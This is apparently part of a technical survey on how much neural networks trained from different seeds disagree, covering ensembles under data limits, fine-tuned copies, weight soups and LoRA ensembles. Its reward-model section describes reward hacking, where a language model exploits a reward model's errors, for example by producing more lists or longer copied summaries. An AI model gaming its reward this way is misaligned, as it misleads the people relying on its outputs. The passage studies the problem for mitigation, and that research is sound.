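Several recent studies fit power laws to uncertainty, as researchers already do for loss. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) mainly varied the amount of training data. With several methods, including deep ensembles of five and ten WideResNets on CIFAR-10, the mutual information followed a power law in the number of training images. They conclude that even large data sets typically leave some epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*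 (2025) also reports scaling laws in training-set size, but for the mean and variance of the test loss across networks. This variance does not measure disagreement directly, because two networks can have the same test loss and still disagree about individual inputs.

Their results on model size depend on the method:

| Models | Method | Effect of more parameters on estimated epistemic uncertainty |
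|---|---|---|
| ResNets with 12 to 60 million parameters | IVON, which learns a distribution over the weights | rises |
| The same ResNets | Monte Carlo dropout | weak or no effect |
| Vision Transformers | Monte Carlo dropout | falls slowly |

None of these comparisons used a deep ensemble, so they are only indirect evidence about seeds. They do show that estimated uncertainty may change because of the estimation method rather than what the model has learned. Rosso and colleagues describe the ResNet experiment as preliminary and suggest that dropout's flat result reflects the method's limits.

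*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* has the best measurements of how disagreement between seeds changes with model size. Disagreement falls much more slowly than the 1/n rule predicts. If depth stays fixed, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so under that rule ten times the parameters should cut disagreement by about 68%. The measured cut, given earlier, is 27% to 37%.

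The paper's own character-level models allow a closer comparison because their depth grows in proportion to their width. Doubling both multiplies the number of parameters by eight. The fitted curves imply that disagreement then falls by 16% on recent web text and 22% on text like the training data, whereas a 1/n rule would give a 50% fall.

These results do not refute the mean-field theory, which holds training time fixed and assumes a particular scaling of the weights. Developers don't have to use that scaling, and they often train larger models on more text. But the theory's rate is clearly a poor guide to how much real language models disagree. The longest comparison runs from Pythia models with 14 million parameters to a pair with 6.9 billion. Disagreement only halved while the number of parameters grew almost 500-fold. (The large pair comes from an older release trained on a filtered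 version of the same data, so the comparison is approximate.)

Once the character-level models had seen about 25 bytes of text per parameter, further training data also changed their disagreement little. Language models could disagree several times more on specialized material such as chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and computer-checked mathematics than on web text, but disagreement on this material still fell gradually as the models grew.

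## Can ensembles beat a single language model of any size when training data are limited?

Ensembles can probably beat a single language model of any size, as long as every model learns directly from the same limited text. In experiments with 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), ensembles reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of unlimited size. The results also suggest that models trained from different random seeds can still make different predictions at any size. But one small model can keep most of the ensemble's advantage if it also trains on text that the ensemble's members generate.

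### Training repeatedly on the same text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha, Liang and Hashimoto ask how low the loss can go when the amount of training text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They expect a shortage of text because the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by 3%.

The obvious response to limited training data is to repeat the text. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on the same amount of new text, but further repetition helps less and less.

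Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. The largest had seven parameters per token, while a common rule for efficient training is one parameter for every 20 tokens. The team first used standard weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. With too many passes over the data, the loss on new text rose, and the 1.4-billion model did worse than the 600-million one. The best loss was 3.75 (log loss per token, in natural logarithms).

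They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes separately for each size. The two larger models did best with about 30 times the standard weight decay and eight passes, while the two smaller ones did best with less weight decay and sixteen passes. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

### Reading a limit from a curve

To estimate how far the loss would keep falling, they fitted a power law to the four results:

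loss = E + A / N^α,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows without limit, the second term vanishes and the loss approaches E. The best fit had A = 0.05, α = 1.02 and E = 3.43.

An exponent close to 1 means that doubling the model's size halves the distance to the limit. By this formula, going from 300 to 600 million parameters lowers the loss by about 0.09, and all further doublings together would lower it by about as much again. The 1.4-billion-parameter model is within about 0.04 of the limit.

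For ensembles, they averaged the members' logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). They then fitted a second power law, with the number of members in place of N, to estimate the limit as the number of members of a given size grows. To estimate the limit as both the number and size of members grow, they repeated this at each of the four sizes and fitted another power law to the four estimates.

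| Recipe | Estimated limit of the loss |
|---|---|
| One model of unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited members of 300 million parameters, with the best settings for a single model | 3.34 |
| Unlimited members of 300 million parameters, with settings tuned for ensembling | 3.27 |
| Unlimited members of unlimited size | 3.17 |

The difference between 3.43 and 3.17 is substantial. It means the ensemble gives the correct next token a probability about 30% higher on geometric average.

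Three members of 300 million parameters already beat 3.43. Size still matters, because even an unlimited number of 150-million members would not reach it.

### Worse members, better ensembles

Models that are worse on their own can make a better large ensemble. At most sizes, Kim and colleagues got the lowest limit on ensemble loss by doubling the number of passes over the data and halving the weight decay, which makes each member overfit more. For a 300-million-parameter model, this raised the loss of a single model from 3.57 to 3.71 but lowered the ensemble limit from 3.34 to 3.27. The gain from averaging therefore rose from 0.23 to 0.44.

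The gain grows with the number of members roughly as the 1 − 1/M rule predicts. With the settings tuned for ensembling, the rule gives a loss of 3.325 for eight members, and the measured loss was 3.32. When applied to both settings, the rule also implies that ensembles of the weaker members do better only when they have more than three members.

Varying only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit. Varying the data order helped slightly more, whereas Fort and colleagues found the reverse for small image classifiers.

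### Would models of unlimited size still disagree?

If they agreed, averaging them would gain nothing, and no ensemble could get below 3.43. The estimate of 3.17 therefore implies that disagreement survives.

Averaging logits makes the connection exact. It is equivalent to taking the geometric mean g(k) of the members' probabilities for each token k, then dividing by the sum Z of all these means so that the probabilities add up to 1. The ensemble's probability for the correct token c is g(c)/Z, and −log g(c) is the members' average loss. Hence

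average member's loss − ensemble's loss = −log Z.

The gain is zero only when all members give the same probabilities, and it does not depend on which token is correct. If two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the first of two classes, Z is 0.894 and the gain is 0.11 whichever class is correct.

The argument holds even though the members behind the 3.17 estimate mostly had weaker regularization than the single models behind 3.43. If 3.43 is the best a single model can do, members with other settings must average at least 3.43, so their disagreement must account for an improvement of at least 0.26. The estimates don't show whether models with the best single-model settings would also keep disagreeing as they grew. At 300 million parameters they clearly disagreed, since averaging them lowered the limit by 0.23.

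Kim and colleagues tested the ensembles on three benchmarks with questions about science and everyday physical situations. The scores give some evidence that needs no extrapolation.

| Member size | Average accuracy of one member | Average accuracy of five members | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 56.2% | 59.4% | 3.2 |
| 300 million | 58.5% | 63.0% | 4.5 |
| 600 million | 59.1% | 63.5% | 4.4 |
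| 1.4 billion | 58.9% | 64.4% | 5.5 |

The gain from ensembling did not shrink as the members grew. It rose, but each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the rise is only suggestive. An ensemble of five 300-million-parameter models also beat a single 1.4-billion-parameter model, which has about as many parameters as the whole ensemble and scored 60.7% with its own best settings.

This seems to conflict with Theisen and colleagues' finding that the relative gain from ensembling image classifiers fell once the classifiers fitted all their training data. Heavy weight decay may have kept the language models from fitting their training text exactly, in which case the results don't conflict.

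Kim and colleagues measured only loss and accuracy. They did not test whether the members disagree more when the ensemble is wrong or the text is unfamiliar, so their results do not show that the disagreement that remains among members is a good estimate of uncertainty.

### How reliable are the limits?

Measurements show that a few small models can beat a much larger one. Eight 300-million-parameter models reached 3.32, while the formula gives about 3.47 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The claim that ensembles can beat a single model of any size depends on the shape of a curve with three adjustable numbers, fitted to only four data points.

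The exponent matters most, and earlier research on single-pass training found an exponent of 0.34 for model size, which means a much slower approach to the limit. A curve with that exponent, drawn through the formula's values for the smallest and largest models, would have a limit of about 3.19, but it would miss the formula's values for the two middle sizes by 0.04 to 0.05, several times the variation between seeds. The fast decline therefore describes the tested sizes well, but the loss could fall more slowly beyond 1.4 billion parameters. A single model might then eventually outperform an ensemble with an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter members.

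The largest model also had an unusual shape, with 16 layers compared with 24 in the 600-million-parameter model. If this shape made it perform worse than a normal 1.4-billion-parameter model, the estimate of 3.43 is too high.

Repeating the single-model fit with other seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02, far less than the 0.26 gap. But this check does not cover the 3.17 estimate, which extrapolates from four limits that are themselves extrapolations. Kim and colleagues advise readers to take the limits "with a grain of salt".

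*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that the standard scaling law, which treats model size and amount of data as separate terms, describes data-limited training poorly, and that a law linking the two fits better. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a separate curve for each amount of text, but they still assumed a power law in model size.

They repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens. At 200 million tokens, a single model trained in the standard way would need about 3.75 times as much text to match their best ensemble, and 5.17 times as much to match the estimated limit. They expect this data advantage to persist with more text. The difference in loss would still shrink, because all the recipes seem to approach nearly the same loss with unlimited text. If so, ten times the text would cut the difference by about 40%.

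### Why a larger model might not catch up

Kim and colleagues explain the result with the idea that networks trained from different seeds learn different features, each enough to identify most examples. Allen-Zhu and Li set out this *multi-view* account in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020).

Suppose 80% of the photographs in each class contain two such features and 20% contain only one. A network that learns one feature per class at random recognizes the 80% and half of the rest, so its error rate is 10%. During training it can memorize the photographs that lack the learned feature, and making the network wider does not change that.

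Members trained from other seeds may learn the other feature. If a member that lacks the relevant feature is undecided rather than confidently wrong, an ensemble misclassifies a photograph only when no member has learned the photograph's one feature. The error rate is then 5% with two members and 2.5% with three. Very wide members would still disagree about photographs with one feature, even though their errors are avoidable.

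Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ensembles improve accuracy on data with this structure. They also argue that deep ensembles work quite differently from ensembles of random-feature models. The "no free lunch" theorem of Ruben and colleagues covers only models whose hidden units cannot learn, so it does not rule out this advantage for deep ensembles.

Allen-Zhu and Li joined ten networks into one and trained them together, but the result barely outperformed a single network. In an early experiment with language models, Kim and colleagues gained only 0.02 from joint training, compared with about 0.2 from training ten 300-million-parameter models separately. The joined network has as many weights and hidden units as the separate ones combined, so size cannot explain the difference. Separate training must matter, as it would if each member had to learn its own way of fitting the data.

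None of this establishes that the account holds for language. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) notes that the hypothesis concerns natural data sets, particularly those for image classification. Kim and colleagues did not look for the features that individual language models had learned. Ordinary overfitting adds errors that differ between seeds, so it could also explain why members trained with more passes and less weight decay gain more from averaging.

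### Fitting the ensemble's knowledge into one model

The limit of 3.43 applies to models that learn only from the original text. Kim and colleagues got below it with a single 300-million model by distillation, which trains a new model (the student) on the output of existing ones (the teachers):

1. They trained eight 300-million models, whose ensemble had a loss of 3.32.
2. They generated about 10 billion tokens of text from the individual members. This worked better than generating text from the averaged ensemble.
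3. They trained a new 300-million model on the original and generated text, with nine batches of generated text for every batch of original text.

The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best 300-million-parameter model trained in the usual way. It kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the parameters. So 300 million parameters are enough to beat the estimated limit for ordinary training at any size, and single models are held back by how they learn from limited text.

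The multi-view account predicts this. The teachers' output reflects all the features they have learned between them, so a student must learn more of those features to imitate it.

But a student can improve considerably without an ensemble. With a single 300-million-parameter teacher whose loss was 3.71, a student of the same size reached 3.43. The student needed original text as well as text generated by the teacher, since a student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07. Allen-Zhu and Li interpret such self-distillation as a hidden ensemble of teacher and student. Even so, a single teacher was enough for more than half of the improvement from 3.57 to 3.36, so disagreement between teachers does not account for all of it.

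### Experiments since then

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* examines when training a second model is a better use of computation than training a larger model or making more passes over the data. Baron and colleagues trained models of up to 398 million parameters on 25 to 400 million tokens, then tested their predictions with larger training budgets.

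With 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe without ensembles reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and more computation then raised the loss. Better training settings delayed the rise, and adding ensembles made the loss fall throughout the tested range, to below 3.20 at 10²⁰ operations. This happened because larger models overfit repeated text faster, while extra members usually reduce overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also reports faster overfitting in larger models, based on hundreds of single models, although strong weight decay reduced overfitting by about 70%.

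Baron and colleagues' formula also fitted the published runs of Kim and colleagues much better than a formula that treats an ensemble as one model with the same total number of parameters. But each of Baron and colleagues' own ensembles also combines several checkpoints from every training run, so their gains do not come only from different seeds.

They give a rule for when at least two members are worthwhile:

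computation > 14,000 × (number of distinct tokens)^1.9.

For 100 million tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly the compute needed to train a 400-million-parameter model for 90 passes over the data. For ten trillion tokens, it would equal the compute for more than a thousand passes by a trillion-parameter model. That extrapolation goes too far beyond the data behind the rule to be trusted, but it suggests that one model is the better choice while text is plentiful.

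Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, used larger members, with 1.8 billion parameters for 100 million tokens. Eight separately trained models, with 32 passes each, reached a loss of 3.048. The outcome was very different when the total budget was only four passes:

| How they spent four passes | Loss |
|---|---|
| One model, four passes | 3.365 |
| Two models, two passes each | 3.501 |
| Four models, one pass each | 3.687 |

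Each new model has to learn the basics before it can contribute anything useful, so splitting a small budget wastes most of it.

Mandal and colleagues then used the same 256 passes to train two models instead of eight. They saved 64 checkpoints from each model and fitted the weight of each checkpoint in the average on held-out text. After an initial phase, each checkpoint learned partly by imitating the one before it. The loss fell to 3.003, or to 3.028 without the imitation. Imitation made the checkpoints within a run disagree less, but it improved the individual checkpoints enough to outweigh that loss of diversity, and Abe and colleagues' image classifiers likewise benefited more from better members than from extra disagreement.

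The two follow-up studies share several authors and much of their setup, so they are not independent of each other. Both confirm that ensembles help when text is scarce and computation is plentiful, but neither repeats the comparison between 3.43 and 3.17.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Developers often add a skill by continuing to train an existing model on specialized text. Kim and colleagues tried this by training Llama 3.2 3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. All ensemble members started from the same checkpoint. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

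| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original checkpoint | 24.3% |
| One pass with default settings | 30.6% |
| One model, four passes and smaller batches | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of two such models | 38.8% |
| Ensemble of four | 40.4% |
| Ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| One pass through 73 billion tokens, with default batch size | 39.2% |

The ensemble of eight beat a model trained on about 18 times as much mathematical text. That comparison overstates the benefit of ensembling, because the model with more text was not trained with the smaller batches, which alone had raised accuracy by about four points. In the fair comparison, with one model trained the same way as the members, the ensemble gained 4.8 points.

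Averaging the weights of the eight models gave an accuracy of 41.3%, slightly better than averaging their predictions, and the resulting single model takes no more compute to run than one member. Weight averaging failed for models trained from scratch with different seeds, scoring close to chance on the science and everyday-physics questions. Models that start from one checkpoint evidently stay much closer together, although they still differ enough for averaging to help.

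## How much do models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint disagree?

Models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint usually disagree less than models pretrained separately, and they share more of their errors. How much less they disagree depends on the inputs. Fine-tuned copies can give nearly the same answers on ordinary test data but very different ones on unusual inputs. The few measurements that cover several model sizes suggest that disagreement between fine-tuned copies grows with the size of the base model, at least up to 3 billion parameters.

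### Why a shared checkpoint limits disagreement

Pretraining a large model several times is expensive, so developers who want an ensemble usually pretrain once and fine-tune several copies. The copies therefore start from the same pretrained weights. In the image classifiers of Fort and colleagues, different starting weights added the most variety. The fine-tuned copies can still differ in the order of their training data and in the random initial weights of any new layers.

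In the NTK limit described earlier, seeds matter only through the function a network computes before training. Copies of one checkpoint start with the same function, so in this limit they all make the same predictions after fine-tuning. They also share any errors in that function that fine-tuning doesn't correct. Real fine-tuning takes larger steps and usually adds a new layer, so the copies differ, but they start out much more alike than networks initialized separately.

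In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) measured how far fine-tuning moves a network's weights. They pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on four other kinds of image. For comparison, they trained networks on the same images from random weights. The table gives the distance between weight vectors.

| Images | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks trained from random weights | Fine-tuned network and its checkpoint |
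|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |

The fine-tuned networks also moved partly in the same direction. On clip art, each ended at a distance of about 157 from the checkpoint, and they were 178 apart. If their movements had been unrelated, they would have been 222 apart. About a third of the squared movement was therefore common to both, and that shared part cannot make them disagree.

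Pairs of networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint made more similar mistakes than pairs trained from random weights, and had far more similar internal features. Neyshabur and colleagues then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between two trained ones. Performance did not drop between two fine-tuned networks, so both lie in one connected region of low loss, often called a basin. It did drop between two networks trained from random weights, even when both had started from the same random weights. A shared starting point therefore keeps two networks in the same basin only if it is already well trained.

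*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* also reports that ensemble members disagree less the later they branch off from a shared training run, and that the decline follows a power law. After branching, the members continue with the data in different orders. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint branch off only after pretraining has ended.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

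Because fine-tuned copies stay close together, a developer can average their weights and get one working model. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues call this model a "soup" in *Model soups* (2022). If a network's raw scores change almost linearly as its weights move between the copies, averaging the weights gives nearly the same result as averaging the copies' scores. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one copy.

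They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and text, 72 times on ImageNet with different training settings. They then averaged either all 72 models or a greedily chosen subset. To build the subset, they tried the models in order of accuracy and kept each one only if adding it did not lower the average's accuracy on held-out images. The last column shows average accuracy on five shifted test sets.

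| Method | ImageNet | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Average of all the weights | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Average of selected weights | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Average of predictions | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Average of selected models' predictions | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The selected weights came close to the ordinary ensemble on ImageNet and matched it on shifted data. With high learning rates, which move the copies further apart, averaging predictions worked better than averaging weights.

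These models differed in more than their seeds, and merging models that differ only in seed may not help. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, found that averaging the weights of image classifiers that differed only in seed was no better than using one of them. Weight averaging did help the eight Llama copies in the previous section. Whether or not it helps, a merged model makes only one prediction, so the user can no longer treat disagreement between the members as a warning sign.

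### More variety from one checkpoint, or more checkpoints

In their main experiment, Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested whether a better search around one checkpoint could replace several checkpoints. They separately pretrained five ResNet-50s on ImageNet with labels and another five without labels. They then compared ensembles of five networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint with ensembles that used all five checkpoints.

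Their best search method fine-tunes one network as usual, then trains the other members starting from that network, with a learning rate high enough to spread them out. The table shows the accuracy of five-member ensembles on CIFAR-100 and on SUN-397, a set of scene photographs.

| Pretraining and task | One checkpoint | One checkpoint, wider search | Five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels, CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.30% | 86.82% |
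| With labels, SUN-397 | 62.23% | 64.20% | 64.65% |
| Without labels, CIFAR-100 | 87.33% | 87.63% | 88.10% |
| Without labels, SUN-397 | 65.77% | 66.37% | 67.04% |

The wider search recovered between 39% and 81% of the difference. On the easier CIFAR-10, five checkpoints were only 0.17 points better than one.

Pushing the networks further from the checkpoint made them differ more, but once they left the low-loss region around it, they lost part of what pretraining had given them. They still fitted the training images, but their test accuracy fell, and adding members made the ensemble worse. Networks from five separate checkpoints avoid this trade-off because each stays close to its own pretrained solution.

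Ensembles from the wider search also did worse than ensembles of ordinary fine-tuned copies on artificially corrupted CIFAR-100 images, a weakness that did not show up on ordinary test images.

In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) compared the two sources of variety on 19 image tasks with 1,000 training examples each. For each ensemble, they fine-tuned 60 models and used held-out data to select up to 15.

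| Models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 70.6% |
| Ensemble from one checkpoint, different fine-tuning seeds | 74.9% |
| Ensemble from one checkpoint, different training settings | 75.6% |
| Ensemble from 15 checkpoints with different pretraining seeds | 76.5% |
| Ensemble that also draws on checkpoints pretrained on specialized subsets | 76.8% |
| One much larger network (ResNet-152x4) | 76.2% |

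Ensembles fine-tuned from a single checkpoint achieved most of the improvement over one ResNet-50. The multi-checkpoint ensembles also varied the learning rate, so the fairest comparison is with the 75.6% row, over which different pretraining seeds added 0.9 points. Extra checkpoints helped more on shifted versions of ImageNet, where Mustafa and colleagues report an average advantage of 2.2 points over ensembles that got their diversity from fine-tuning.

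### Near agreement on one test, wide disagreement on another

The best-known evidence that fine-tuned copies of a model can differ comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned one BERT checkpoint 100 times on MNLI, a data set for classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final layer.

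On new MNLI examples, all 100 copies had an accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time. Every copy got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong. The disagreement rate was 6.9% and the error rate about 16%, so the disagreement-error ratio of Theisen and colleagues is about 0.43, well below their threshold of 1.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test that requires some sensitivity to syntax. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy on examples of this type ranged from 0% to 66%, so the worst and best copies must have disagreed on at least 66% of them.

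A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. Few training examples contradict this shortcut, so how far a copy relies on it depends on the seed. The copies therefore disagree on questions that the data leave open, as the epistemic reading predicts. The copies were consistent on most of the other HANS categories.

The result also qualifies the claim that fine-tuned copies share one region of low loss. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work on the same 100 models by Juneja and others, who found that the copies that used syntax and those that relied on the shortcut lie in separate regions.

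*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) covers GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks, and reports that changing the random seed noticeably changes models' individual answers as well as their overall scores. A low disagreement rate on one test set is therefore poor evidence of how much fine-tuned models disagree elsewhere.

### Reward models

Developers use *reward models* to train language models on human preferences. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score r. Its training data are pairs of responses that people have compared, and it treats the chance that people prefer response 1 to response 2 as

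1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. This can lead it to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. An ensemble should help if its members make different mistakes, because a response that one member scores too highly will get a lower score from the others.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between copies of a reward model could show where it needs more data. They fine-tuned the copies from one language model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each copy had a new random final layer and trained on its own random half of the comparisons, with each comparison in that half counted twice.

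They first let a model with 417 million parameters choose which 4,096 comparisons to learn from. Choosing those on which the members disagreed most was no better than choosing at random. To find out why, they measured the disagreement against known errors:

1. They trained one reward model, the oracle, on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth.
2. They trained an ensemble on a smaller set of comparisons, with labels drawn at random from the oracle's probabilities.
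3. They calculated the rank correlation between the members' disagreement on a comparison and the ensemble's distance from the oracle.

The correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

These correlations look worse than they are, because even a perfect estimate of uncertainty would not predict individual errors well. A model can be right by luck about something it knows little about. If errors were normally distributed and the logarithm of their variance had a standard deviation of 1 across inputs, the logarithm of the true variance would correlate at only 0.41 with the logarithm of the squared error. The ensemble's failure to choose useful comparisons is better evidence against it, although Gleave and Irving note that random choice may be hard to beat on this task.

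They suspected that the members were too alike because they came from one pretrained model, but they did not train an ensemble from several. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did so in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained T5, a Transformer language model, from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. Pretraining stopped before one full pass through the text, so models with different pretraining seeds also saw somewhat different text, and the comparison includes a little data variance as well as seed variance.

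Preference training determines a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, since adding 5 to both scores, r₁ and r₂, leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Two ensemble members could therefore appear to disagree even when they rank every response identically. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

All 25 models had similar accuracy on new comparisons like those in training, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. They differed more when used to choose the best of many responses. The table shows how often the summary chosen from 64 beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble averages the scores of five members.

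| Reward model size | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds, one checkpoint | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Different pretraining seeds gave more than twice the gain of different fine-tuning seeds at every size. The advantage was smaller for a conversational assistant, where single 3-billion-parameter reward models scored 77.9%, ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds scored 80.5%, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds scored 81.6%. The larger reward model used as the judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble members, so it may share some of their errors. When a different language model judged the 3-billion-parameter results, both kinds of ensemble still beat single reward models. Pretraining seeds kept their advantage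 for summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly for the assistant.

Training an assistant against a reward model optimizes for its scores more strongly than using it to choose among 64 responses. With the smallest reward models and a weak penalty for drifting from the original assistant, the larger reward model gave the trained assistant's responses an average score of −0.35 after training on one reward model, 0.04 after training on five with different fine-tuning seeds, and 1.22 after training on five with different pretraining seeds.

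Neither kind of ensemble prevented errors that all its members shared. In the human comparisons, about 8% of the assistant's responses were lists, among both preferred and rejected responses. After training against the ensemble with different pretraining seeds, about half were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Ensembles helped little on that task, and the source of their diversity made hardly any difference.

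Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training moves the language model towards responses unlike those in the preference data, and that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction on those responses. This shared error is bias, as defined earlier. Pretraining the members separately doesn't reduce the error when it comes from the preference data they all learned from.

### Adapters and separate heads

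Even fine-tuning one checkpoint several times becomes expensive when every copy has billions of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the pretrained weights W and learning a small correction to some of the weight matrices:

new weights = W + αBA,

where α is a fixed number, B has only r columns and A has only r rows. The number r is the rank. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows and r = 8, A and B together contain about 82,000 numbers, compared with 26 million in W. B starts at zero, so every member begins as an exact copy of the pretrained model. The members differ because A starts at random and the data come in a different order.

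In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) trained such ensembles on LLaMA-13b, a language model with 13 billion parameters. Each adapter took up 30 megabytes, compared with 25 gigabytes for the full model. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, five adapters together were usually more accurate and better calibrated than one. Varying the data order contributed more to the gain than varying the random initialization of A.

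Ensemble members still agreed too confidently on wrong answers. After training on only 411 science and mathematics questions, an ensemble had an accuracy of 41% and a calibration error of 0.40. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 81%, which five members can reach only if most favor the same option. Its log loss was 4.04, whereas giving each of the four options a probability of 25% would have resulted in a log loss of 1.39.

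Strong weight decay prevented these very high losses, and ensembling improved the results further. Two other remedies, early stopping and penalizing predictions that differ from the pretrained model's, could remove the gain from ensembling when applied strongly. Both keep the members close to the checkpoint and therefore to each other.

Better calibration is also weak evidence of useful disagreement. In *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), a single network with an adapter was better calibrated in most experiments than an ordinary ensemble of 16 networks, so training fewer weights may explain much of the improvement in calibration. The paper recommends a low rank because calibration can get worse as the rank rises.

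Higher adapter ranks seem to make members more diverse. In *POETS* (2026), which uses adapters on a language model's last layer, raising the rank from 16 to 256 increased disagreement, and so did giving each member a different random weighting of the data. *ST-LoRA* (2026) compares adapters with full fine-tuning on agricultural images. When neither method randomly altered the training images, adapter members were less diverse than fully fine-tuned ones. Random alterations narrowed the difference, and the adapter members then had higher mutual information than the fully fine-tuned members.

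Researchers still interpret disagreement between adapters as epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) estimates it with five rank-8 adapters, and *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) calculates mutual information between adapters for each token. These estimates can only reflect uncertainty that the adapters' training leaves unresolved. If the frozen model has learned something false and fine-tuning doesn't correct it, every ensemble member repeats the error. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) makes this dependence on the pretrained model explicit by treating that model as the Bayesian prior, the starting belief that the fine-tuning data then revise.

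Members of a reward-model ensemble often share even more than a pretrained checkpoint. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) freezes a language model with about 2 billion parameters and trains ten output layers, or heads, with 2,048 weights each. Training a linear head on frozen features usually has one best solution, so heads with different seeds move towards the same predictions as they train. Any remaining disagreement may reflect unfinished training more than a lack of data.

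*RewardUQ* (2026) uses slightly larger heads and preserves their diversity by penalizing movement away from their random starting weights. The amount of disagreement then depends partly on the chosen penalty strength. Adapters may be the better choice against reward hacking, since *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which they outperformed linear heads.

### Does a larger base model reduce the disagreement?

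The most direct measurements, in the appendix of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper, support the opposite conclusion. The table shows the chance, calculated from their published figures, that two reward models pick different responses from the same set of candidates.

| Task and reward model size | Same checkpoint | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 41% | 70% |
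| Summaries, 770 million | 45% | 74% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 57% | 74% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 45% | 68% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 49% | 68% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 53% | 66% |

Larger reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint disagreed with each other more than smaller ones did. Disagreement among reward models with different pretraining seeds changed little with size, so the difference between the two groups narrowed.

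The scores also differ more between larger reward models. The summary that a reward model scores highest out of 64 gets a score well above that model's average. Another reward model from the same checkpoint gives that summary most of the same increase, but the missing share grew with model size, from 5.5% to 7.7% and then 11.3%. On the assistant task, with 32 responses to choose from, it grew from 8.0% to 10.0% and then 11.5%.

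The gain from ensembling did not shrink either. In the summary task, an ensemble of five reward models fine-tuned with different seeds had about 5% fewer failures than a single reward model at the smallest size, 11% fewer at the middle size and 14% fewer at the largest.

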